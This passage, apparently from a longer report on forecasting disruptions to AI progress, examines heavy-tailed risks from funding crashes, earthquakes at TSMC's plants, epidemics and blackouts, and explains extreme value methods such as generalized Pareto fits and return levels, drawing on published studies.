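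Measuring output per person also misses some of the damage. An epidemic that killed half of a country's people and halved its output would leave output per person unchanged. Barro and Jin also warn that data are most often missing for the worst collapses, because the government has collapsed or is fighting a war. They expect these gaps to raise the estimated exponent only slightly. But they accept that about 5,000 annual observations could easily include no example of a far worse kind of disaster with a 0.01% chance per year.

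Hanson's conclusion is therefore sound for falls in average income but much weaker for threats to human survival. It also has little bearing on AI funding, because investment in one industry can fall much further than national output.

### How a crash could reach AI companies

A company can pay for a data center from its profits, by selling shares or by borrowing. The largest technology companies can rely mainly on profits. AI developers that spend more than they earn depend on investors, and companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrow heavily to buy them. When share prices fall, a company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders may ask for higher interest or refuse to lend. If AI developers then rent fewer chips, the companies that own the chips lose income they need to repay their loans.

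The telecoms bust after 2000 shows how sharply a financial crash can cut investment in a technology. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for the internet traffic they expected. Then share prices collapsed and lenders withdrew. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network builders, went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry cut its capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003. Revenue at Corning, a major maker of optical fibre, fell from about $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2002. Investment collapsed even though internet traffic grew every year.

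If purchases of AI computing power fell steadily to half their starting level over three years, the world's stock would end up about 1.8 years behind a path of 2.6-fold annual growth. Most of that delay comes from the loss of growth, since purchases that stayed flat for three years would cause a delay of 1.6 years. These figures measure purchases in computing power, and the same changes in spending would cause shorter delays because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve.

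### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

Chip shares fell sharply in the last months of 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*, reported that by mid-October they had fallen for eight trading days in a row, the longest run since 2008, and saw no credit crisis behind it. Holloway (2026), in *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%*, noted that reports disagreed about the length of the run, but thought investors' worries about CoreWeave's credit were real.

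The fall then continued. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which follows chip companies listed in the United States, lost more than 10% in both October and November, or more than 19% in total. It had not had two such months in a row since 2008 (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It had risen so much earlier in the year that on 2 December it was still 35.9% above its level at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*). It passed 10,000 points on 3 December and lost 6.4% the next day (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

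By early December, AI companies showed little sign of buying fewer chips. TSMC had raised its forecast for 2026 revenue during the year, and EconoTimes reported that chip companies were still emphasising demand from AI and data centers. But such statements partly reflect orders placed months earlier, before the fall in share prices could affect them. Telecoms spending was also still at its peak in 2000, when telecoms shares had already begun to fall. The largest buyers of AI chips usually announce their spending plans for the year in January or February, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test of whether they are cutting back.

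### Which record suits a funding shock

An index of the whole market can hide a collapse in one industry. If companies that make up 10% of an index lose 80% of their value and the rest stay level, the index falls by 8%. Between 2000 and 2002, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 49%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 78%. On 4 December 2026, the S&P 500 fell by 1.5% and the chip index by 6.4%. Indexes also replace companies that fail, so their later values reflect the survivors. A broad index will understate AI companies' losses less as they come to make up more of the market.

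National accounts leave out even more. Barro and Jin's data include five American collapses in GDP, the last of which ended in 1947, so the telecoms bust does not appear. Share prices can also exaggerate a funding shock. The crash of October 1987 was one of the fastest in history, but the American economy kept growing and companies kept investing.

The closest match to a funding shock is a fall in one industry's investment over several years, measured from peak to trough, as in telecoms after 2000 and British railways after the boom of the 1840s. There are too few such cases to estimate a tail exponent, but they suggest a plausible severity, such as a halving of investment over three years. A forecaster can estimate how often such busts happen by counting long falls in the share prices of industries that were investing heavily and checking how many of those falls led to large cuts in spending.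 Barro and Jin's record is more useful for a collapse of the whole economy, in which even the most profitable companies might stop building data centers.

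## The record of earthquakes, epidemics and blackouts

An earthquake can stop a chip plant, an epidemic can keep skilled people from work, and a blackout can idle a data center. Researchers know much more about the sizes of these events than about the losses they cause. One catalog lists more than 33,000 earthquakes between 1977 and 2010, but only a handful have ever interrupted production at TSMC.

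### From magnitude to energy

The Gutenberg–Richter law, which dates from the 1940s, relates an earthquake's magnitude to how often such earthquakes happen. If N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more in a region, then

log₁₀ N = A − b·m.

Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region over a given period follows log₁₀ N = a − bM. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1 almost everywhere. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are therefore about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 6 or more.

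This looks like an exponential tail, but magnitude is itself a logarithm. The underlying quantity is the seismic moment M, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that slips times the distance it slips. The energy released is roughly proportional to it. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, use the conversion

m = (2/3)·(log₁₀ M − 9),

with M in newton-metres. One step in magnitude multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32. Substituting this into the Gutenberg–Richter law gives

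N ∝ M^(−2b/3),

which is a power law. With b = 1, the tail exponent is 0.67 and the density exponent is 1.67.

### Why the law needs an upper cutoff

With a tail exponent of 0.67, the mean energy of an earthquake is infinite, because each step up in magnitude adds about three times as much to the total energy as the step before. But the energy comes from tectonic plates that move only a few centimetres a year, so the total must be finite.

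Seismologists therefore change the law at the top. Some cut it off at a maximum magnitude. Others taper it, for example with

P(M > x) = (x/M₀)^(−a) · e^((M₀ − x)/M_c),

where M₀ is the threshold and M_c is called the corner moment. At the corner, the chance is about 37% of what the pure power law gives, and beyond it the chance falls very quickly.

One way to find the corner is to fit a tapered curve to the catalog. Kagan and Jackson did this for the zone from Japan to Kamchatka, using earthquakes from 1977 to 2010. They estimated a tail exponent of 0.61 ± 0.04 and a corner magnitude of 8.7. The 95% range for the corner started at about 8.2 but had no upper end, because those 34 years contained too few giant earthquakes to show where the power law stops.

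The method they prefer uses the plates. Over a long period, earthquakes must release the moment that plate motion builds up. For a power law that stops at M_max, this means

χ·μ·W·L·v = λ · a/(1 − a) · M₀^a · M_max^(1−a).

On the left, χ is the share of the motion that earthquakes release, μ is the stiffness of the rock, W and L are the width and length of the fault, and v is the speed of the plates. On the right, λ is the yearly number of earthquakes above the threshold. Seismologists can estimate everything except M_max without having seen a giant earthquake.

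As a rough example, the same zone is 3,000 km long and has about 12.5 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5.8 or more. Suppose the plates move 8 cm a year, the fault is 104 km wide, the stiffness is 49 gigapascals and earthquakes release half the motion. The maximum magnitude is then 8.9 if a is 0.61, and 9.2 if a is 0.67. Doubling the left-hand side raises the maximum by 0.5 to 0.6. Kagan and Jackson calculated a corner magnitude of 9.0 to 9.7 in all the world's major subduction zones, where one plate slides under another.

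### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and did more than $300 billion of damage. Japan's official hazard map was based on an assumed maximum magnitude of about 7.7 for the area. The earthquake released about 126 times as much energy as one of that size.

Kagan and Jackson blame the underestimate on the habit of guessing the maximum magnitude from past earthquakes. Many seismologists also divided the fault into segments and assumed that no earthquake could be larger than its segment. Even the catalog fit, which put the lower limit for the corner magnitude at 8.2, would have shown that 7.7 was too low.

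They made that argument after the event, and earlier estimates of the maximum magnitude varied widely. In the 1990s, estimates based on plate motion put it at 8.5 to 8.7 for subduction zones. Kagan and Jackson's statistical estimate for the whole world, in 2000, was about 8.3. In 2004, a study that Kagan co-wrote raised the subduction-zone figure to about 9.6. Their companion paper, *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), combines the 2004 figure with the finding that all subduction zones have statistically the same maximum, and concludes that every major zone could exceed magnitude 9. So a magnitude 9 earthquake was consistent with the 2004 estimate, but someone who read all the estimates before 2011 could reasonably have expected a lower maximum.

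Kagan and Jackson estimate that an earthquake as large as the one in 2011 happens off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years. The previous one may have been in 869, which would make the gap 1,142 years. In a Poisson process, a gap that long has a 5% chance if events happen every 382 years on average, and a 2% chance if they happen every 300 years. The estimate is easier to defend if the 1611 earthquake was about as large, as some researchers suggest. Worldwide, the fitted law predicts 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more per century, and five occurred in the last hundred years of the record.

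The earthquake also stopped two plants, owned by Shin-Etsu and MEMC, that together made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips. The larger plant took months to recover fully, but world chip sales rose slightly in 2011, helped by inventories and other wafer makers. If the supply of new AI chips fell by a quarter for four months today, the formula for lost supply would give a delay of just under four weeks.

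TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that it buys some raw materials from a single source, and that a disaster in the country of origin could cut off the supply.

### Earthquakes at TSMC's plants

Taiwan has many earthquakes, and TSMC has published what several of them cost.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Shaking or distance | Recovery | Cost to TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | 7.5 | over 100 km from Hsinchu | full power on day 5, most output back after 8–9 days | NT$2.8 billion in sales; at most NT$1 billion in profit |
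| April 2024 | 7.2 | intensity 5 at Hsinchu, 4 at Tainan | over 70% of tools in 10 hours, all in 3 days | NT$3 billion |
| January 2025 | 6.4 | a few tens of km from the Tainan plants | a few days | NT$5.3 billion |
| December 2025 | 7.0 | intensity 4 at Hsinchu, 2–3 in the south | nearly full output expected in 2 days | minor |
| July 2026 (Japan) | 7.1 | Kumamoto, one plant | one week | little effect on revenue expected |

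(The profit figure for 1999 and the losses for 2024 and January 2025 are after insurance. Intensity is on Taiwan's scale, which runs from 0 to 7.)

In 1999 the main problem was electricity. TSMC (1999) had enough standby power to shut its equipment down in an orderly way, but not to run production. According to Semiconductor Digest, the company had only a quarter of its usual power on the third day, and its output was at 20% on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth. TSMC's own figures suggest a slower recovery. A week after the earthquake, it had released 90% of its equipment for production but expected output to reach only 80% by the end of the month. Either way, the company lost about six or seven days of normal output and also had to scrap 28,000 wafers. TSMC's president had warned that the effect would be much larger and longer if full power did not return, but the company dismissed that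 scenario once full power was back.

The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's largest in 25 years, but it caused no power cut at TSMC's plants. It shook Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan at intensity 5, and Taichung and Tainan at 4, Taiwan News reports. TSMC reported no damage to buildings or critical tools in its *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), and expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. If output recovered along with the tools, the company lost less than one day of production.

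The earthquake of January 2025 released much less energy but cost more because it was close to the plants in Tainan, which make some of TSMC's most advanced and expensive chips. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives a range of 10,000 to 20,000 affected wafers, compared with a daily output of about 37,000. TSMC (2025) again found no structural damage.

TSMC's southern plants kept running during the deep offshore earthquake of December 2025, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025). Press estimates put losses for Taiwan's whole chip industry at tens of billions of Taiwan dollars. TSMC's share was minor, and Chen and Chen credit this to precautions the company took after 1999 (*TSMC's secret behind countering quake risks*).

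The magnitude 7.1 Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026 interrupted production at TSMC's plant in Japan (Liu, *TSMC Kumamoto fab faces first major quake test with chip-material supplies secured*, 2026). The plant was back to normal a week later (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, 2026), and an analyst expected little effect on TSMC's third-quarter revenue (Focus Taiwan, *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue*, 2026). A longer stop would have done little harm to AI because the plant makes older kinds of chips.

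Although TSMC's January 2025 earthquake loss was the largest in Taiwan dollars, its losses have fallen relative to sales. The profit lost in 1999 was up to 1.4% of that year's sales of about NT$73 billion, compared with about 0.1% of annual sales in both 2024 and 2025. By this measure, the company has become roughly ten times less vulnerable, though insurance may have covered a different share of the damage each time.

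#### What a direct hit could do

The list is incomplete (an earthquake near Tainan in 2016 also ruined wafers), but adding similar cases would not help much. The costs so far came mainly from scrapped wafers, recalibrated tools and power cuts. An earthquake strong enough to break buildings or shift the foundations under the most delicate machines would cause a different kind of loss, because the company would have to rebuild and buy new equipment. A curve fitted to stoppages of a few days therefore cannot give the chance of one that lasts a year.

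TSMC states in its 2024 annual report that most of its plants are in areas prone to natural disasters. Its quick recoveries are good evidence only about moderate shaking, so a forecaster estimating the chance of a direct hit should start from the seismic hazard at Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, and then ask engineers how long repairs would take after shaking of intensity 6 or 7.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. For the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated a shape parameter of 1.62 (standard error 0.52), which gives a tail exponent of 1/1.62 = 0.62. The density exponent is also 1.62, by coincidence.

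Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the mean death toll of epidemics would be infinite if the size of the world's population did not limit it. But the 95% interval for their shape parameter runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which means a tail exponent between 0.38 and 1.66. The mean is finite when the exponent is above 1, so it could be finite even without the population limit. They got a similar result after changing each death toll at random by up to 20%, but estimates for ancient plagues can be wrong by much more than that.

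Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal describes the same data about as well. He also fitted a power law above about 33,000 deaths and got a tail exponent of only 0.34. The three curves give these chances for an epidemic that has already killed 200,000 people:

| Deaths exceed | Cirillo and Taleb's curve | Corral's power law | Corral's lognormal |
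|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 13% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 1% | 5% | 0.7% |

Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) measured epidemics in a different unit, deaths per year of the epidemic as a share of world population. In this unit, a short epidemic counts for more than a long one with the same death toll. They studied epidemics since 1600, whose intensities span four orders of magnitude, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. They also found that the yearly number of epidemics has changed over time, so a constant rate is a poor assumption.

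Neither unit measures a loss of AI inputs. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet TSMC's revenue rose by about 30% in 2020 as people working from home bought more electronics. Epidemics leave machines intact, and a chip plant can isolate its staff or run with fewer for a while. A much deadlier disease could still stop production if engineers died or refused to come to work. No modern case shows how many absences a plant could withstand.

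### Blackouts

A blackout can spread because when one power line switches off, its power shifts to other lines. If those overload and switch off too, the remaining lines must carry even more. Each step can multiply the damage, as it can when a war escalates.

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues studied North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects their results with later ones. The density exponent for unserved energy (the electricity customers would have used if the power had stayed on) was between 1.3 and 2.0 in North America, about 1.6 in New Zealand and about 1.8 in China. The share of blackouts in the tail that are more than ten times the threshold falls from about 50% at an exponent of 1.3 to 10% at 2.0.

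The exponent also depends on how a blackout's size is measured. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found 2.3 ± 0.3 for the number of customers affected in American blackouts, using the 59 that hit more than about 230,000 customers. In seven years of European data, the exponent was 1.7 for unserved energy but 2.1 for the amount of power lost. Unserved energy has the heavier tail because it also depends on how long the power stayed off. Restoration times at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the north-western United States, had a density exponent of 1.84, and the longest were even more common than that fit predicts. These times may overstate how long customers were without power, since a line can be out of service while power reaches them another way.

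Carreras, Dobson and colleagues suggested that power grids settle into a state in which blackouts of every size occur, because rising demand pushes a grid toward its limits and repairs after each blackout pull it back. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyzes 427 North American blackouts and questions this explanation. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) tests its power-law fits with p-values, but these cannot establish the cause either.

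#### Data centers and chip plants without power

Most data centers have batteries that last minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or more. If a longer blackout shut down 10% of the world's AI compute for three days, the loss would equal about seven hours of the world's total AI computing. Even a record-breaking blackout would therefore hardly delay AI progress, unless it lasted months or damaged equipment that is slow to replace, such as large power transformers.

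Data centers can also make a disturbance worse. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centers using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost at once, leaving grid operators with a sudden surplus of electricity to manage. As data centers grow, such reactions could turn a small fault into a large blackout, so power-law exponents estimated from past blackouts may not apply to future ones.

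Chip plants are more vulnerable because a power cut can ruin wafers and contaminate equipment. Samsung's plant in Austin lost power during a winter storm in February 2021. The worst of the Texas blackout was over within days, but the plant took more than a month to return to normal.

### The exponents compared

| Event | Unit | Published exponent | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, all subduction zones | seismic moment | b = 0.96 | 0.64 |
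| Earthquakes, Japan to Kamchatka | seismic moment | tail, 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | deaths | shape, 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Epidemics (Corral) | deaths | tail, 0.344 | 0.34 |
| Epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | deaths per year, share of world population | tail, 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Blackouts, North America | unserved energy | density, 1.3–2.0 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Blackouts, Europe | unserved energy | density, 1.7 | 0.7 |
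| Blackouts, Europe | power lost | density, 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Blackouts, United States | customers affected | density, 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Outages, Bonneville | restoration time | density, 1.84 | 0.84 |

Most of these tail exponents are below 1, including the 0.53 for battle deaths in wars. The exponents for earthquakes (0.61) and epidemics (0.62) are close, but this means little because the first is for energy and the second is for deaths.

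### Why losses can have a different tail

Suppose a loss Y grows as a power of the physical size X, so that Y = c·X^k. Then

P(Y > y) = P(X > (y/c)^(1/k)) ∝ y^(−a/k).

If an event's size has tail exponent a and the loss grows as the k-th power of size, the loss has tail exponent a/k. Kagan and Jackson find that the length of a fault rupture grows as the cube root of the seismic moment, so k is 1/3. The moment has a tail exponent of 0.67, which gives length an exponent of 0.67 × 3, or about 2. If damage were proportional to the length of coast or the number of towns along the rupture, its tail would be far thinner than that of the energy.

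Defences make damage rise less smoothly with the size of a shock. The sea defences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant allowed for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. A wave of 5 metres would have done almost no damage, but in 2011 the waves reached about 14 metres, about two and a half times the design height, and caused meltdowns. By May 2012 the accident had led Japan to shut down all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity.

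A defence that works only against shocks up to a certain size removes small losses from the record. If it fails completely above that size, the largest losses remain as frequent and severe as before. A forecaster who sees only small losses after a company improves its defences therefore cannot tell whether extreme losses have become less likely. At TSMC, better anchoring of tools has clearly reduced the cost of moderate earthquakes, but its effect in a very strong one is unknown.

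Concentrated production matters even more. Suppose an earthquake has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying any given site. If one site makes all the chips, the world loses its whole supply once in 1,000 years on average. If ten distant sites share production equally, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least half the supply in one year is less than one in a trillion. This assumes the sites fail independently. Taiwan's sites do not, because they share a power grid and one earthquake can hit them all. The April 2024 earthquake shook all the main clusters at intensity 4 or 5.

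Once an earthquake has stopped every plant in a cluster, a stronger one cannot cut a larger share of supply, but it can make the stop last longer. TSMC buys key equipment from a limited number of suppliers, often with long delivery times. ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, sold 44 of them in 2024. Replacing 100 at that pace would take more than two years, even if no other customer received any. Replacing ten would take less than three months of ASML's output. The length of a stop therefore depends heavily on how many plants need new equipment at the same time.

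## Estimating the tail from few observations

Earthquakes have stopped TSMC's plants only a few times, and never for more than days or weeks, but a forecaster may need to estimate the probability of a year-long stop. Extreme value theory can be used to extrapolate beyond the largest observation in a short record. It uses one family of curves for heavy tails, thin tails and tails with an upper limit, so a forecaster can use the data to choose between them instead of assuming a power law. With few observations, however, there is often too little data to tell which type of tail is right.

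### The generalized Pareto distribution

The method relies on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the 1970s. Suppose we set a high threshold and record only the amounts by which observations exceed it. For nearly every continuous distribution in common use, these amounts come closer to following a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, whatever the data look like below it. For a threshold u, this distribution is

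P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), for x ≥ u,

where the vertical bar means "given that". The scale σ (sigma) has the same unit as the data and sets the typical size of the excesses. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly very large ones become rare.

If ξ is below zero, the tail has an upper limit at u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is above zero, the tail approaches a power law with tail exponent 1/ξ, and when σ also equals ξu, the formula is exactly the power law (x/u)^(−1/ξ). The table shows how strongly the tail depends on ξ when σ is 10 hours of lost chip output.

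| ξ | Type of tail | Chance of passing the threshold by more than 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | upper limit 50 hours above the threshold | 0 |
| 0 | exponential | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | power law, a = 2 | 2.8% |
| 1 | power law, a = 1 | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | power law, a = 0.67 | 16% |

The theorem does not specify how high the threshold has to be. For a normal distribution, ξ is zero in the limit, but Belzile and Davison note that convergence is so slow that fits to real samples give a negative ξ. A lognormal also has a ξ of zero in the limit, even though its tail is heavy. A fitted ξ therefore describes the tail near the data and may not hold much further out.

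### Exceedances or yearly maxima

An older method keeps only the largest value in each year. Yearly maxima approach a related curve, the generalized extreme value distribution, with the same ξ. If shocks above the threshold arrive as a Poisson process at rate λ per year, the chance that a year's largest shock is no bigger than x is

exp(−λ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

which is the generalized extreme value distribution in another notation.

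Keeping only yearly maxima wastes data, because it drops the second-largest event of a bad year and keeps the largest event of a quiet one. Many statisticians therefore consider exceedances over a threshold more efficient. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, argue that either method can be better, depending on how the data arise. When extremes cluster, Bücher and Zhou prefer exceedances for estimating quantiles and maxima for estimating return levels.

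Exceedances are the practical option for rare shocks. If shocks come once every five years on average, 82% of years contain none and so have no maximum to record.

### From a threshold to a return level

The twelve invented shocks used earlier to fit a power law can also illustrate this method. Their severities ranged from 11 to 600 hours of lost chip output, and the threshold was 10 hours. If the shocks occurred over 60 years, λ is 0.2 per year.

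#### Choosing the threshold

A common tool is the mean excess plot. For each candidate threshold v, the analyst averages the amounts by which larger observations exceed v. If a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1 applies above u, the expected value is

e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). It rises for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential and falls if there is an upper limit. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) notes that only the generalized Pareto family gives a straight line. The analyst picks the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight.

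For the twelve shocks, the mean excess is 70 hours over a threshold of 10, 126 over 20 and 220 over 40. Without the 600-hour shock, it is 23, 35 and 50. The mean excess rises with the threshold in both cases, but the slope is about 5 with the 600-hour shock, which implies a ξ of 0.83, and 0.9 without it, which implies 0.47. If ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, and a plot of mean excess against threshold is misleading because any finite sample still gives a finite line. Most of the fitted tails for wars and epidemics have a ξ above 1.

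A stability plot still works in that case. The analyst fits the distribution at many thresholds and looks for the lowest one above which ξ stays roughly constant. The scale σ changes with the threshold u, but σ − ξu should also stay constant. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) warns that both the stability plot and the mean excess plot require subjective judgement. The two can also lead to different thresholds. In *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013), which combines Finnish and Swedish data, the mean excess plot alone suggested 30, but the final choice after a stability plot was 20.

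#### Fitting the curve

Maximum likelihood chooses the ξ and σ that maximise

−k · ln(σ) − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ ln(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ),

where k is the number of exceedances. No simple formula gives the answer, so a computer searches for it. For the twelve shocks, ξ is 1.13 and σ is 11.9 hours. The power law fitted earlier had a tail exponent of 0.86, which corresponds to a ξ of 1.16, so the two fits nearly agree.

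#### Computing the return level

The T-year return level is the size that shocks exceed once in T years on average. The expected number of shocks above x in T years is λT times the chance that one shock exceeds x. Setting this to 1 and solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ) · ((λT)^ξ − 1).

In 100 years we expect 20 shocks, so the 100-year return level is

10 + (11.9/1.13) · (20^1.13 − 1) ≈ 310 hours,

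or about 13 days of the world's chip output. A "100-year" shock can easily come sooner. The chance of at least one in any given century is 63%, and the 60-year record already contains a much larger shock. That isn't surprising either, since twelve shocks have a 46% chance of including at least one above a level that one in 20 exceeds.

#### Putting an interval on it

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, runs from about −400 to 1,000 hours here. A negative loss is impossible, and the upper end is far too low because the uncertainty is much greater above the estimate than below it.

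Profile likelihood gives a lopsided interval. For each candidate return level, the analyst finds the best-fitting ξ and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every level whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the twelve shocks, it runs from about 78 to 26,000 hours, or 3 days to 3 years. This interval still leaves out the uncertainty in λ.

An alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates the return level from each of many resampled datasets and takes the middle 95% of those estimates as the interval. With twelve shocks, about 35% of the resampled datasets would omit the largest one, so the bootstrap is unreliable for such a short record.

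### How much precision a short record loses

With k exceedances, the standard error of ξ is approximately

(1 + ξ)/√k.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many events. Belzile and Davison suggest using at least about 20 exceedances to fit the curve. The table compares that minimum with a record of 331 exceedances, assuming ξ is 1.5, σ is 15 hours, the threshold is 10 hours and shocks come once every five years. Under these assumptions, the 100-year return level is about 890 hours.

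| Exceedances | Standard error of ξ | 95% range for ξ | 100-year return level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | 0.14 | 1.23 to 1.77 | 480 to 1,700 hours |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 2.60 | 98 to 13,800 hours |

With 331 events, the top of the range for the return level is 3.5 times the bottom. With 20 events, it is 140 times the bottom, and the range runs from four days of lost output to 19 months. The range for ξ with 20 events includes both tails with a finite variance and tails with an infinite mean. At this rate of shocks, collecting 20 events takes a century and collecting 331 takes more than 1,600 years.

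These ranges hold σ fixed. Estimating σ as well narrows the range for 20 events to between four days and about a year, because overestimates of ξ usually come with underestimates of σ. But the standard error formula assumes a large sample, and maximum likelihood estimates can be badly biased in a small one.

The Hill estimator gives a more precise estimate of ξ, but only if the tail follows an exact power law. The standard error is then ξ/√k. With 20 events that is 0.34 instead of 0.56, and the 100-year level lies between about 125 and 6,400 hours.

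Rainfall is an easier case. When Belzile and Davison fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the Padua rainfall, using between 34 and 663 exceedances, their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the 100-year level stayed between 108 and 125 millimetres. They also found that maximum likelihood performs worse when ξ is 0.5 or more, though they remark that such tails are rare in applications. Tails this heavy are common among wars, epidemics and blackouts, so a forecaster of AI shocks should expect less stable results than a hydrologist gets.

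### The chance of an attack like September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, had far more data than most forecasters of rare shocks. They used 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. They left out the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749, and used the rest to estimate how likely an attack of that size was. The largest remaining attack, a 2007 bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

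A simple version of the calculation uses the power law fitted above 10 deaths, which has a tail exponent of 1.4. The chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 0.04%. With 994 such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%.

To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the attacks 10,000 times, refitted the curve each time and averaged the resulting chances. They did this for several curves:

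| Curve | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

Likelihood tests could not distinguish the power law from the other two curves. Clauset and Woodard averaged over the resampled fits of each curve but not across curves, because a single combined figure can hide uncertainty about the tail and give an interval that is too narrow. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, since no curve gave it a negligible chance.

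The answer also depended on the data. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, with an interval of 12–85%. For 2012 to 2021, the forecasts ranged from 4%, using a lognormal and 400 deadly attacks a year, to 94%, using a power law and 10,000 a year. If attacks continued at the 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year, the forecast was 19–46%. Much of the spread therefore came from the rate of attacks, which the tail does not determine.

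#### A different answer from the same data

Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the same attacks and got much lower chances:

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | 90% interval for ξ | Chance of an attack like September 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.63 | 8.9% |
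| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | −0.45 to 0.25 | about 0 |

Their mean excess plot suggested that a threshold of 10 was too low. They also doubted that 853 attacks were comparable to September 11, and likened the problem to using ordinary thunderstorms to predict rainfall from tropical storms. But they acknowledged that the power law's results depend much less on the threshold.

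With 33 attacks, the interval for ξ includes both a tail with an upper limit and a moderately heavy one, so the data are too few to rule out a very large attack. Yet the 90% interval for the chance itself runs only from 0 to 0.2%. Reich and Porter took the near-zero chance as a sign that September 11 was an outlier. A forecaster can conclude, more worryingly, that a standard procedure, applied carefully, almost ruled out something that had happened.

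Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow. In another comment under the same title, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data in six set-ups. The 90% intervals contained the true chance about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two, even though each sample had 1,000 observations.

### Pooling and older records

If one record is too short, a forecaster can combine it with others. Ten industries with 20 stoppages each would give 200 events, and the standard error at a ξ of 1.5 would fall from 0.56 to 0.18. This assumes all ten have the same ξ. If they don't, the pooled estimate will be precise but wrong for each of them. Pooling also helps less when one shock hits several industries at once, because those events are not independent.

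Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, pooled 4,055 records of economic losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the 27 European Union countries between 1980 and 2023. The largest 5% of the losses made up 64% of the total. The researchers estimated a 95% probability that a loss as bad as the worst 1% would be between about €5 billion and €37 billion. The largest loss on record was €35 billion, in Germany in July 2021.

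Their range covers both the error in the estimated ξ and σ and the randomness of the next event, which would remain even if ξ and σ were known exactly. A confidence interval for a return level covers only the estimation error. The analysis treats the events as almost independent and gives floods, storms and heatwaves the same tail, which is a strong assumption for such different hazards.

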